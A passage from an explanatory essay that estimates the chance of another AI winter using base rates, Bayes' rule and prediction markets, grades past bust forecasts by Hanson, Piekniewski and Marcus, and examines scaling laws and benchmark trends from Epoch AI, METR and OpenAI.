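| Next 10 years, exponent *k* | 13% | 23% |
| Next 10 years, exponent *k* + 1 | 23% | 33% |
| Next 10 years, Jeffreys prior, counting only boom years | 30% | 44% |

The formula treats 2026 like 1998, when AI had no boom that could end. The last row corrects this by counting only 1956 to 1973, 1980 to 1987, and the years since AlexNet in 2012, which reduces *T* from 70 to 38. The dates are debatable, but a winter can begin only after a boom, so an average over quiet and busy years understates the risk in busy ones.

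The choice of prior matters this much only because there have been so few AI winters. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of another great earthquake in Chile by the start of 2030. Two priors gave 62% and 76% with the dates of the last three great earthquakes, but 56% and about 60% with the dates of the last fourteen.

The uncertainty about the rate is larger than any of these differences. With one winter in 70 years, the 90% range for the rate runs from one winter every 400 years to one every 18. The chance of a winter within ten years could therefore be from about 2% to 43%.

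A short record is an even worse guide. Huxiu's figures show no year since 2013 in which private investment in AI fell by half. Applied to those twelve years, the formula that Sevilla and Erdil recommend gives a 45% chance of such a fall within ten years. A 70-year record that includes a winter gives only 18%, because the prior has much less influence on a longer record. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

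The most defensible starting estimate for the chance of another winter in the next ten years is probably between 18% and 30%. Only the slump after 1987 clearly counts as an AI winter, so the column for one past winter fits better. The upper figure allows for the current boom.

### How to update the estimate

These estimates ignore nearly everything people know about the present boom. According to Arbital, Laplace used his rule to estimate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, given that it had risen every day for 5,000 years, and got odds of about 1.8 million to one. Anyone who knows how the Earth turns has a much better basis for a forecast. The rule is only for someone who has no other reason to think one rate more likely than another.

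Bayes' rule adds the missing knowledge. In its simplest form, it uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a winter is coming, divided by its probability if none is.

Suppose a survey finds that a large share of companies cancel their AI contracts at the first renewal. As invented figures, say we would expect this result in 60% of cases where a winter begins within ten years and in 20% of cases where none does, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If the chance of a winter was 18% before the survey, the odds were 18 to 82, or 0.22. Multiplying by 3 raises the odds to 0.66, and dividing 0.66 by 1.66 gives a new chance of 40%.

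| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 18% | Starting from 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 7% | 12% |
| 1 | 18% | 28% |
| 3 | 40% | 54% |
| 10 | 69% | 80% |

A large ratio needs evidence that would be rare if AI were going to keep its funding, and warnings in the press are too common to qualify. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026) describes a study of nearly 800,000 articles in the Economist over 170 years. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, but collapses followed about 5.7% of the time. If journalists warn this freely, a single warning is hardly more likely before a crash than at other times, so its ratio is close to 1. The study also found that unusually intense warnings usually preceded lower returns, especially for technology shares, so a sustained run of them should have a somewhat higher ratio.

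Falling share prices are better evidence, but they can have causes unrelated to AI's prospects. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 26% of its value in a month in late 2026, and 8% in the week its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, according to Protos' *Jensen Huang’s exit caps a year of wrecked Nvidia predictions* (2026). His exit could have hurt the shares even if demand for AI were booming, so the 8% drop is almost no evidence of a winter.

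It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. By 1 December an index of chip companies had fallen 45% from its peak and Nvidia nearly 40%. Nvidia is a large part of the index, so multiplying the odds of a winter by a separate likelihood ratio for each fall would exaggerate the chance of a winter.

Sales growth and enthusiasm can be strong shortly before a winter or even during one. American sales of the more expensive expert-system tools were still growing in 1989, and attendance at the AAAI conference peaked just before the bust. The ratio for either therefore shouldn't be far below 1.

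Nobody can calculate these ratios from history, because there have been only one or two winters, too few to show how often companies cancel contracts before one. The ratios are judgements, and using Bayes' rule only requires people to state them openly.

### A forum post that said 5%

*The prospect of an AI winter*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%. It defined a winter as a drop of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. The post was a reply to William Eden, who had argued on Twitter that AI systems were too unreliable, that a shortage of computing power would keep them from getting much better, and that they would not make enough money.

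The author blamed the earlier winters mainly on AI's failure to produce impressive results, and thought the latest systems had already produced them. Their reliability on any particular task was also improving quickly. About two years earlier, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had failed in all 50 attempts to sort a list of ten single-digit numbers, even with 32 examples. ChatGPT sorted such lists correctly in all five attempts.

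The post counted two past winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. With that count, the yearly formula would have given about a 22% chance in 2023 of another winter in the following seven years. Lowering 22% to the author's 5% takes a likelihood ratio of about one fifth, which means treating the good results and fast adoption as about five times more likely if no winter was coming. That is a lot to infer from a few months of ChatGPT.

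One of the post's arguments has since failed, because investment in driverless cars had collapsed by the end of 2023. The author thought this investment had barely declined, if at all, because it had exceeded $12 billion in 2021, and argued that funding for language models might also level off rather than collapse if they disappointed people.

Readers also objected to the definition. One guessed that the dot-com crash would have met it, even though internet use kept growing. This reader put the chance of a 50% fall above 30%, but thought it would be unfair to call that a winter. The author agreed that the definition was permissive and said this was deliberate, because if a winter was unlikely even on generous terms, Eden's case was weaker still. According to a footnote in the post, corporate investment in AI apparently fell 49% between 2014 and 2015, almost enough to meet the definition,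 yet hardly anyone remembers 2015 as a winter.

The post's definition can also miss a real disappointment. The same reader thought an "AI autumn" more likely, in which investment stays steady and people keep using AI for what it does well, but progress slows and some problems turn out to be intractable. The definition would not count this as a winter.

### What the betting markets define

Prediction markets offer more recent estimates. People bet real money on Polymarket and play money on Manifold, and the price of a "yes" bet serves as an estimate of the chance. ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) recorded Polymarket's price on two dates, and Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* reproduces its rules. Manifold has two comparable questions, *AI bubble pops in 2026?* and *Will the AI bubble pop before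 2028?*.

| Market and date | What has to happen | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, December 2025 | The seven largest technology shares fall 20% for three months, or the Nasdaq-100 index falls 15% and major media blame an AI bubble | End of 2026 | 45% |
| Manifold, April 2026 | At least three major AI companies' shares fall 30% for three months, or venture funding for AI falls, and news outlets call it an AI crash | End of 2027 | 39% |
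| Polymarket, June 2026 (ClearMarket) | Three events from a list happen within 90 days | End of 2026 | 21% |
| Polymarket, October 2026 (24/7 Wall St.) | The same | End of 2026 | 6% |

Polymarket's list includes a 50% fall in Nvidia's shares, a 40% fall in a fund of chip stocks, the bankruptcy of OpenAI or Anthropic, the sale of OpenAI, and a collapse in the rental price of one of Nvidia's chips. Three of these together would be a disaster for the industry, whereas a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 is fairly common.

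Polymarket's price fell from 21% to 6% between June and October, mostly because less time remained. At a constant risk, a 21% chance with 211 days left would fall to about 9% with 82 days left. Traders had therefore become only slightly more confident.

The 6% price dates from 10 October, days after AI shares peaked. By 1 December the chip index had probably fallen far enough to meet the 40% condition, but Nvidia had not yet fallen 50%. Oracle, a large supplier of computing power for AI, had lost 70% of its value, though it had peaked more than a year earlier. If a third major AI company's shares fell 30% and all three stayed down for three months, the Manifold question about 2028 could come out as "yes", provided the news outlets blamed AI. The same autumn could therefore count as a burst bubble on one site but not on the other.

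Two members of the Effective Altruism Forum chose to bet on revenue instead of share prices. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 that a crash would come by the end of 2026. They agreed to call it a crash if at least two of these three things happened:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
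- Nvidia's revenue from data centres falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

These stakes break even at a one-in-six chance, or about 17%. Remmelt put his chance of winning at roughly one in four. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, and expected that if he himself lost, it would mostly be due to something like fraud or internal turmoil at one company. Nvidia's revenue was still growing strongly when its shares fell in the autumn, so that fall did little to help Remmelt.

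These bets are mostly forecasts of a crash, which may or may not turn into an AI winter. None is about a winter that lasts several years. The Manifold questions could come out as "yes" after three bad months, and Polymarket's after a single bad quarter, so their odds are not directly comparable with the 18% to 30% for a winter beginning within ten years.

Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* defines a winter by progress instead of money. The answer is "yes" if people act to pause AI development and AI capabilities appear to stop improving for at least twelve months. In September 2025, traders gave this a 24% chance before 2031. A government ban could cause that kind of winter while investors were still eager to fund AI. This has never happened, so neither formula can estimate its chance.

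## How well have forecasts of the next bust done?

Drew McDermott's 1984 worst case for AI had a five-year time frame, so Haigh could later check it against events. People who have predicted a bust since 2016 have rarely set a deadline, and they have meant different things by "bust". In a discussion that AIhub (2020) published, Oskar von Stryk offered three meanings of "AI winter": overheated expectations cool down, funding falls, or progress stops. Steve Hanson, another participant, said people usually mean a fall in funding.

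A forecaster can be right about money and wrong about technical progress, so each forecast needs two grades. Huxiu's record of private investment in AI is enough to grade most forecasts on money, because that investment has never halved in a year since 2013.

### Hanson's pipes

In December 2016 the economist Robin Hanson compared deep learning to a new kind of pipe in *This AI boom will also bust*. He argued that an invention that makes every pipe cheaper is worth a great deal, because most of the value of pipes lies in the many small ones. An invention that improves only the largest pipes allows impressive demonstrations but brings much smaller gains.

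Hanson thought deep learning suited large prediction problems, because it needed a lot of data and scarce specialists, while most firms had small ones. A computer scientist had told him that most firms that wanted advanced AI really needed linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, on cleaned-up data. He suspected that firms were using the expensive method because it was fashionable, and that their losses might outweigh the gains from a few big successes.

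He then considered a well-known 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. If that were true, he reasoned, firms should already have been finding huge new revenues in many areas, but he heard that most attempts did worse than older methods. Driverless cars would not change his mind, he said, because ten more occupations as big as driving would have to disappear in the same period before automation clearly exceeded its historical pace. He concluded that deep learning could not remake the world economy in two decades, and that the boom "must soon bust" to the extent that it rested on such hopes.

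Ten years later the bust has not come, so Hanson was wrong about "soon". His forecast was conditional, and one could defend it by saying that the boom never rested on those hopes, but investors put in more money as the companies' claims grew larger. His two decades run until 2036, and so far AI has not come close to automating half of all jobs. He did not predict that the technology would stop improving.

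He didn't foresee that deep learning would also come to suit problems with little data. In 2016 a firm usually needed its own data and specialists to train a network for its problem. Now a supplier trains one language model on an enormous amount of text, and someone with a single letter to translate can use it without any training data.

### The winter that driverless cars would start

Filip Piekniewski, who had proposed a rival design for machine vision, wrote in *AI winter is well on its way* (May 2018) that a winter was "almost certain" at some point, and "perhaps sooner rather than later". The post had nearly a quarter of a million views within six months, according to his follow-up, *AI winter - update*.

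His main technical argument was that making networks bigger no longer helped much. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable weights. He guessed that newer networks had a thousand times as many, and doubted that they were even a hundred times as capable. Image recognition had levelled off once networks used about a hundred times AlexNet's computing power. He argued that more computing power helped little without far more data, which in practice only simulated games could supply. He also counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, which had dropped from 0.8 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018, though this is weak evidence.

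Piekniewski was wrong about data, because the internet held a vast supply of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it two years later, and larger language models kept improving.

Piekniewski's more interesting forecast was about money. In *AI winter addendum* (2018), he argued that today's profits matter less than how much people have invested and what return they expect. He believed that driverless cars were both the focus of that investment and the use of AI least likely to work. He predicted that each death caused by a driverless car would halve the number of venture capitalists willing to back AI.

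Funding for driverless cars did collapse after 2021, but the rest of the field was barely affected. Piekniewski had picked a part of AI that was heading for a bust and overestimated its importance to the field. He also dismissed Waymo's cars as remote-controlled vans that would run at a massive loss. The cars still need some remote help, but they drive themselves and now make up a large taxi service.

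Others at the time were less gloomy. *AI Winter Sets In*, from about 2019, found little sign of an approaching winter, despite DeepMind's heavy costs to its owner, Alphabet. The blog Bayesian Investor guessed that busts would become shorter and milder because companies learn from their results faster than universities do. Private AI investment fell after 2021 but recovered within a few years, which fits that guess well.

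### A plateau in 2020 and a wall in 2022

In the BBC's *Researchers* (January 2020), researchers said AI was entering a new phase. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described "a general feeling of plateau", and Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University preferred "AI autumn" to "AI winter". But Neil Lawrence of Cambridge thought AI was still in its "wonder years". None of them said how far funding would drop or which ability would stop improving.

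The BBC reported a feeling rather than a forecast, so its report is too vague to grade. It still described the years ahead poorly, since OpenAI published GPT-3 within months. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, made one of the more specific remarks, and it has held up better. He said that adding data and computing power was not appropriate for every problem, which is consistent with it working very well on some.

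Gary Marcus of New York University, also quoted in the BBC's report, had been predicting limits for longer than anyone else quoted there. In 2018 he wrote in *Deep learning* that the technique "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. He made the case at length in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022.

Marcus disputed the idea that larger models would keep getting better. Researchers at OpenAI had published scaling laws, fitted formulas that describe how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. Marcus objected that these formulas measured how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding them, and that they were observations that might stop holding, like Moore's law for computer chips. He cited research on models larger than GPT-3 in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness,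 reasoning and common sense.

Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combined neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. His best example was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. A purely rule-based program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. He thought it won because players cannot memorise a dungeon that changes every game.

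OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after the essay, and it could sort lists that GPT-3 could not. Reasoning and common sense, two of Marcus's four measures, then improved enormously. He was closer to right about truthfulness, since language models still invent facts. The rebuilt Alexa, in which a language model chooses which conventional program to run, is also a kind of hybrid.

Marcus has since treated the essay as a success. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he recalled that it had used the phrase "diminishing returns" and explained why scaling would not lead to human-level AI. But diminishing returns are a much weaker claim than a wall, because progress can slow without stopping.

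### The scare of 2025 and the 95%

By September 2025 people were talking about an AI winter again. Kahn recounts that a Bloomberg columnist asked whether it had finally come and that the Telegraph declared the next one was on its way. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many users, and Sam Altman had called some AI start-ups overvalued. Kahn also lists studies that seemed to cast doubt on the technology, including one by the research group METR in which programmers worked 19% more slowly with an AI assistant.

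The most influential evidence came from an MIT project. According to the headlines, it had found that 95% of companies' pilots, or trials, of generative AI failed. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, had reviewed 300 public projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. They reported how many organisations got how far:

| Stage | General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | Tools for a specific task |
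|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully put into use | 40% | 5% |

The 95% comes from the last cell. Challapally and colleagues called it a failure rate, but it includes the four in five organisations that never piloted a tool for a specific task. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) pointed out that 5% out of 20% means a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. Among those that piloted general chatbots, four in five succeeded.

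Wiblin's figure of a quarter is also uncertain. He suspects that the percentages come from the 52 interviews, in which case about ten organisations ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. With three successes in ten, Laplace's rule gives a 90% range from 14% to 56%. Success meant that users or executives had reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. Wiblin considers this a very strict standard, but it is hard to know how strict it was because it depended on what people said in interviews.

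Two other objections are stronger. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) complained within days that the figure had no data behind it. Wiblin adds that all four people behind the study were developing or selling the kind of AI agents it recommended. Readers had to request the study through an online form, so most journalists couldn't check any of this.

Other surveys do not show that pilots were failing more often than before. Fortune (2025) cited the consultancy Capgemini's 2023 finding that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, compared the 95% with an October 2025 Wharton report in which 75% of companies already reported a positive return. These surveys used different definitions, and Wharton's relied on companies' own judgement of their spending.

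Senator had cited the 95% figure as a sign that companies were again having trouble fitting AI into their work. Companies did have this trouble, since people told Challapally and colleagues about brittle tools that didn't suit their tasks, but the figure doesn't measure it.

Investors recovered quickly. That October, Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide AI spending would reach nearly $1.5 trillion in 2025 and pass $2 trillion in 2026. Rowan Curran of Forrester told her that companies were adjusting inflated plans without abandoning AI. His firm sells advice on technology, but private investment in AI did more than triple between 2023 and 2025. Models also kept improving. Wiblin recalls that the 2024 models, which many of the pilots used, could not work out that a marble falls out of an upturned cup.

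| Forecast | Deadline | Money | Technical progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2016 | "Soon" | Wrong | No forecast |
| Piekniewski, 2018 | None | Right about driverless cars, wrong so far about AI | Wrong |
| Researchers quoted by the BBC, 2020 | None | Too vague | Too vague |
| Marcus, 2022 | None | No forecast for AI as a whole | Mostly wrong, partly right about truthfulness |
| Headlines of 2025 | None | Wrong for the first year | Mostly no forecast |

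The last row stops at one year because AI shares fell steeply in the autumn of 2026. Nobody can yet say whether funding will fall too.

### Why an early forecast can still come true

Piekniewski compared forecasting an AI winter to forecasting a stock market crash, which is sure to come at a time nobody can predict. But a forecast with no deadline is likely to come true eventually, even if the forecaster knows nothing about AI. If the chance that a winter begins is 18% in every decade, the chance of at least one is 63% within 50 years and 86% within a century.

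He also argued that enthusiasm would last until shortly before the end, because people who have already invested keep praising the technology while they look for somebody to buy their stake, so hype fades only when the buyers run out. This partly fits the 1980s, when attendance at the AAAI conference peaked two years after Minsky and Schank aired their doubts and only a year before the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Enthusiasm in the years after a warning is therefore poor evidence that the warning was wrong, though it doesn't support the warning either, since a healthy industry also attracts enthusiasm.

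A forecast that comes true late may be of little use to anyone who acted on it. A founder who took Piekniewski's advice in 2018 and left the field would have missed the boom. Even if private investment in AI halved from its 2025 level, it would be about $172 billion, more than in 2021 or in the year driverless cars peaked.

### Experts who expected too little

The forecasts above came from prominent sceptics, but experts who answer surveys have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly asks AI specialists and skilled forecasters for predictions, reported in 2026 that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models.

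In earlier cases, Hans Berliner had doubts about deeper search in chess seven years before Deep Blue's victory, and Mitchell had doubts about conversational companions the year before ChatGPT. Like Piekniewski and Marcus, both had identified real weaknesses in the methods of their day. They wrongly assumed that more computing power or a new method would not get around those weaknesses.

Cautious forecasts have sometimes been right. In 1966 a committee saw no immediate prospect of good machine translation, and it was correct for at least two decades. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because the current boom looked to him like the earlier ones. His forecast could be proved wrong sooner, but it can't be confirmed until the century has passed.

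By contrast, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, came to think their dates for general AI were too optimistic and moved them later during 2025 and 2026. In October 2025, Goldman also found that hopes of human-level AI by 2027 were fading. These changes are compatible with experts underestimating progress on benchmarks, because a model can pass a mathematics test years ahead of schedule and still be unable to do a mathematician's whole job. However, the revised dates show only that opinions changed, whereas the benchmark forecasts have already come due and can be checked against results.

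### Whether the discount helped

After 2016, people who drew on past busts to predict that money would soon leave AI or that progress would stall did badly. But the historical record itself never implied that a winter was close. In December 2016, when AI was 60 years old, the yearly formula gave a 21% chance of another winter within ten years if one past winter is counted, and 32% if two are.

Three imaginary forecasters in 2016 estimate the chance of a winter by the end of 2026. An enthusiast says 5%, a forecaster who uses the formula says 21%, and a pessimist who takes "soon" literally says 90%. Unless the autumn's fall in AI shares turns out to be the start of a winter, none came. The three had given that outcome chances of 95%, 79% and 10% respectively, so it favours the formula over the pessimist by about eight to one, but the enthusiast over the formula by only 1.2 to one. Ten years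 without a winter are strong evidence against confident predictions of an early one, but they can't show whether a moderate discount was too large.

The best-known forecasts probably make sceptics look worse than they were, because cautious forecasts attract less attention. A post that gave an AI winter a one-in-five chance would be unlikely to have drawn a quarter of a million views.

The discount worked much better for predicted dates. Anyone who doubted the carmakers' schedules in 2016 was right. Marcus opened his 2022 essay with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote, it had not replaced a single radiologist. He was right to distrust Hinton's date, though later in the same essay he wrongly expected deep learning to hit a wall.

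## Does predictable progress from scaling break the pattern?

Marcus expected progress to stall because he doubted that scaling laws would keep holding. Others see the same laws as the main reason to think this boom differs from earlier ones. In 1957 Simon extrapolated from a handful of working programs. An AI company today can train some small models, plot their errors against the computing power each one used, and extend the line to estimate how well a much larger model will do before paying to train it. If such estimates are reliable, the poor record of forecasts based on demonstrations may be a bad guide to forecasts based on measured curves.

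### How a scaling law works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error on one token, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "mat" and the model gave it a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69. A 25% chance gives 1.39, and a 100% chance gives 0. Researchers average the loss over text that the model never saw in training. This average is also called log-perplexity, and a value of 0.69 means the model does as well as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

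*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic scaling law as:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

*L* is the loss, and *C* is the computing power used for training, or else the amount of data or the size of the model. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* is a constant, and α (alpha) sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as *C* grows.

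For language models α is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error above the floor by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89.

| Computing power | Error left above the floor |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1 million times | 50% |

The total loss falls by a smaller percentage, because only the part above the floor can shrink. If the loss is 0.90 and the floor is 0.60, ten times the computing power shrinks the 0.30 above the floor by 10%, to 0.27, which brings the total down to 0.87. In practice, nobody knows where the floor is.

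Small reductions in loss have gone along with large changes in what models can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, a fall of only 8%.

### Wrong advice from a good curve

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), OpenAI researchers published the original fits, precise power laws linking the loss to model size, the amount of text and computing power. When they used the fits to divide a fixed computing budget, the result favoured very large models trained for relatively few steps. Companies followed this advice and built larger models without giving them much more text.

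That advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers trained more than 400 models and found that when a model's size doubles, its training text should double too. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same computing power as an older model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and about four times as much text. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 2020 mistake came from fitting the early stages of training runs instead of finished ones.

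The corrected rule is about 20 tokens of text for each weight. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, which comes to 120N² when D is 20N. A company with ten times the computing power should therefore build a model about 3.2 times as large and train it on 3.2 times as much text.

The field's best-known curve misled companies for about two years, but other researchers could discover the mistake by running more experiments, which nobody could have done with Simon's speech. The corrected law is still a fit to the tested range. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating it as a universal theorem, although *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again found approximate power laws in new experiments.

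### The measured record

A company can estimate a model's loss from a scaling law, but customers care about what the model can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Release | Model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
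| December 2024 | o1 | 143 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |

Epoch AI later gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 167. The best score rose by about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since September 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch.

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), uses a more intuitive unit, time. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour.

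The horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

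The 95% confidence interval for that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks, even though it had just raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). If a model solves 28 of those 31, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than most of them, and the estimate depends heavily on three failures. METR had also estimated, rather than measured, how long many of the long tasks take humans. It therefore treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the best models passed that mark in the spring of 2026.

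Models approached the maximum score on mathematics tests even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch published in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6%. The two scores come from slightly different sets, because Epoch revised the problems in June after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

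METR responded to the shortage of hard tests with a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update has much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did much worse at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

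### The curve that bent

The best evidence on scaling came out the same month, when OpenAI published the loss, or prediction error, of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. OpenAI had kept this sample out of the training text, so the models could not score well by memorising it, as they can on benchmarks whose questions leak onto the internet.

Pretraining loss has fallen unevenly. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored almost the same as GPT-4 had nearly three years earlier. Over the same period, the Epoch index rose from 126 to 153.

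The record since 2023 counts against the claim that scaling laws made recent progress predictable. From 2023 to 2025, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed while the models became far more capable. A forecaster who extended the trend in January 2026 would have missed the acceleration that began weeks later.

The acceleration doesn't refute the scaling laws, which link the loss to computing power rather than to the date. If α is 0.05 and we ignore the floor, ten times the computing power would take GPT-4's loss from 0.91 to 0.81. That fall would take four and a half years at the old pace and less than eight months at the new one. How fast a company moves along the curve depends on how soon it builds bigger computers and finds better methods. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to AI doing the research.

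The bend may also be partly a measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, because OpenAI's sample is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new method splits the same code into 90 tokens instead of 100, the average loss per token rises by 11% even though the model predicts the code equally well. Such a change could make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was.

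Even so, the data are hard to reconcile with a plateau in scaling. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed them as rare confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that larger training runs still improve models.

### What a lower loss is good for

OpenAI admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. GPT-4 could work through problems in written steps, and models with a loss below 0.8 turned out to be strong at cybersecurity and mathematics. The company expects new abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A scaling law can therefore help a company judge whether a bigger model will predict text better, but it doesn't show whether the model will be worth buying for a hospital.

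Surprises have gone in both directions. OpenAI's model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, though this is a second-hand account of a very large claim. In the same year, Epoch AI found that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

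Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that posts sharing METR's chart tend to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The best way to check that claim is to look at records of what AI does inside the companies that make it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam used such records to work out the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The result was about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's tests gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of about four hours in early 2026. Naam puts the gap between the benchmark trend and real work at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

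Part of the gap arises because METR's human times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. That still leaves a factor of three or four to explain. METR's original tasks also had answers that a computer could check, which excluded much of the messiest work.

But real work is improving too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for research tasks that its AI agents attempted on their own:

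| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate at least doubled in seven months, though it varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam's complaint that the benchmarks exaggerate is fair, but OpenAI's figures don't suggest that progress has stalled.

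### Why the units are misleading

People who accept the benchmark scores still disagree about what a steady rise in them means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI works like the Celsius scale, where one degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature, so one extra point on a benchmark can reflect a small or a very large gain in ability. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

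The time horizon has this defect too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. He found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Part of the early exponential growth came from a range in which longer tasks were only slightly harder.

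So "exponential" describes METR's unit better than it describes AI. But this objection applies equally to claims that progress is slowing, so it doesn't support the sceptics. If models found the longer tasks disproportionately hard, a steady doubling of the horizon would mean that their underlying ability was growing faster.

### Scaling by other means

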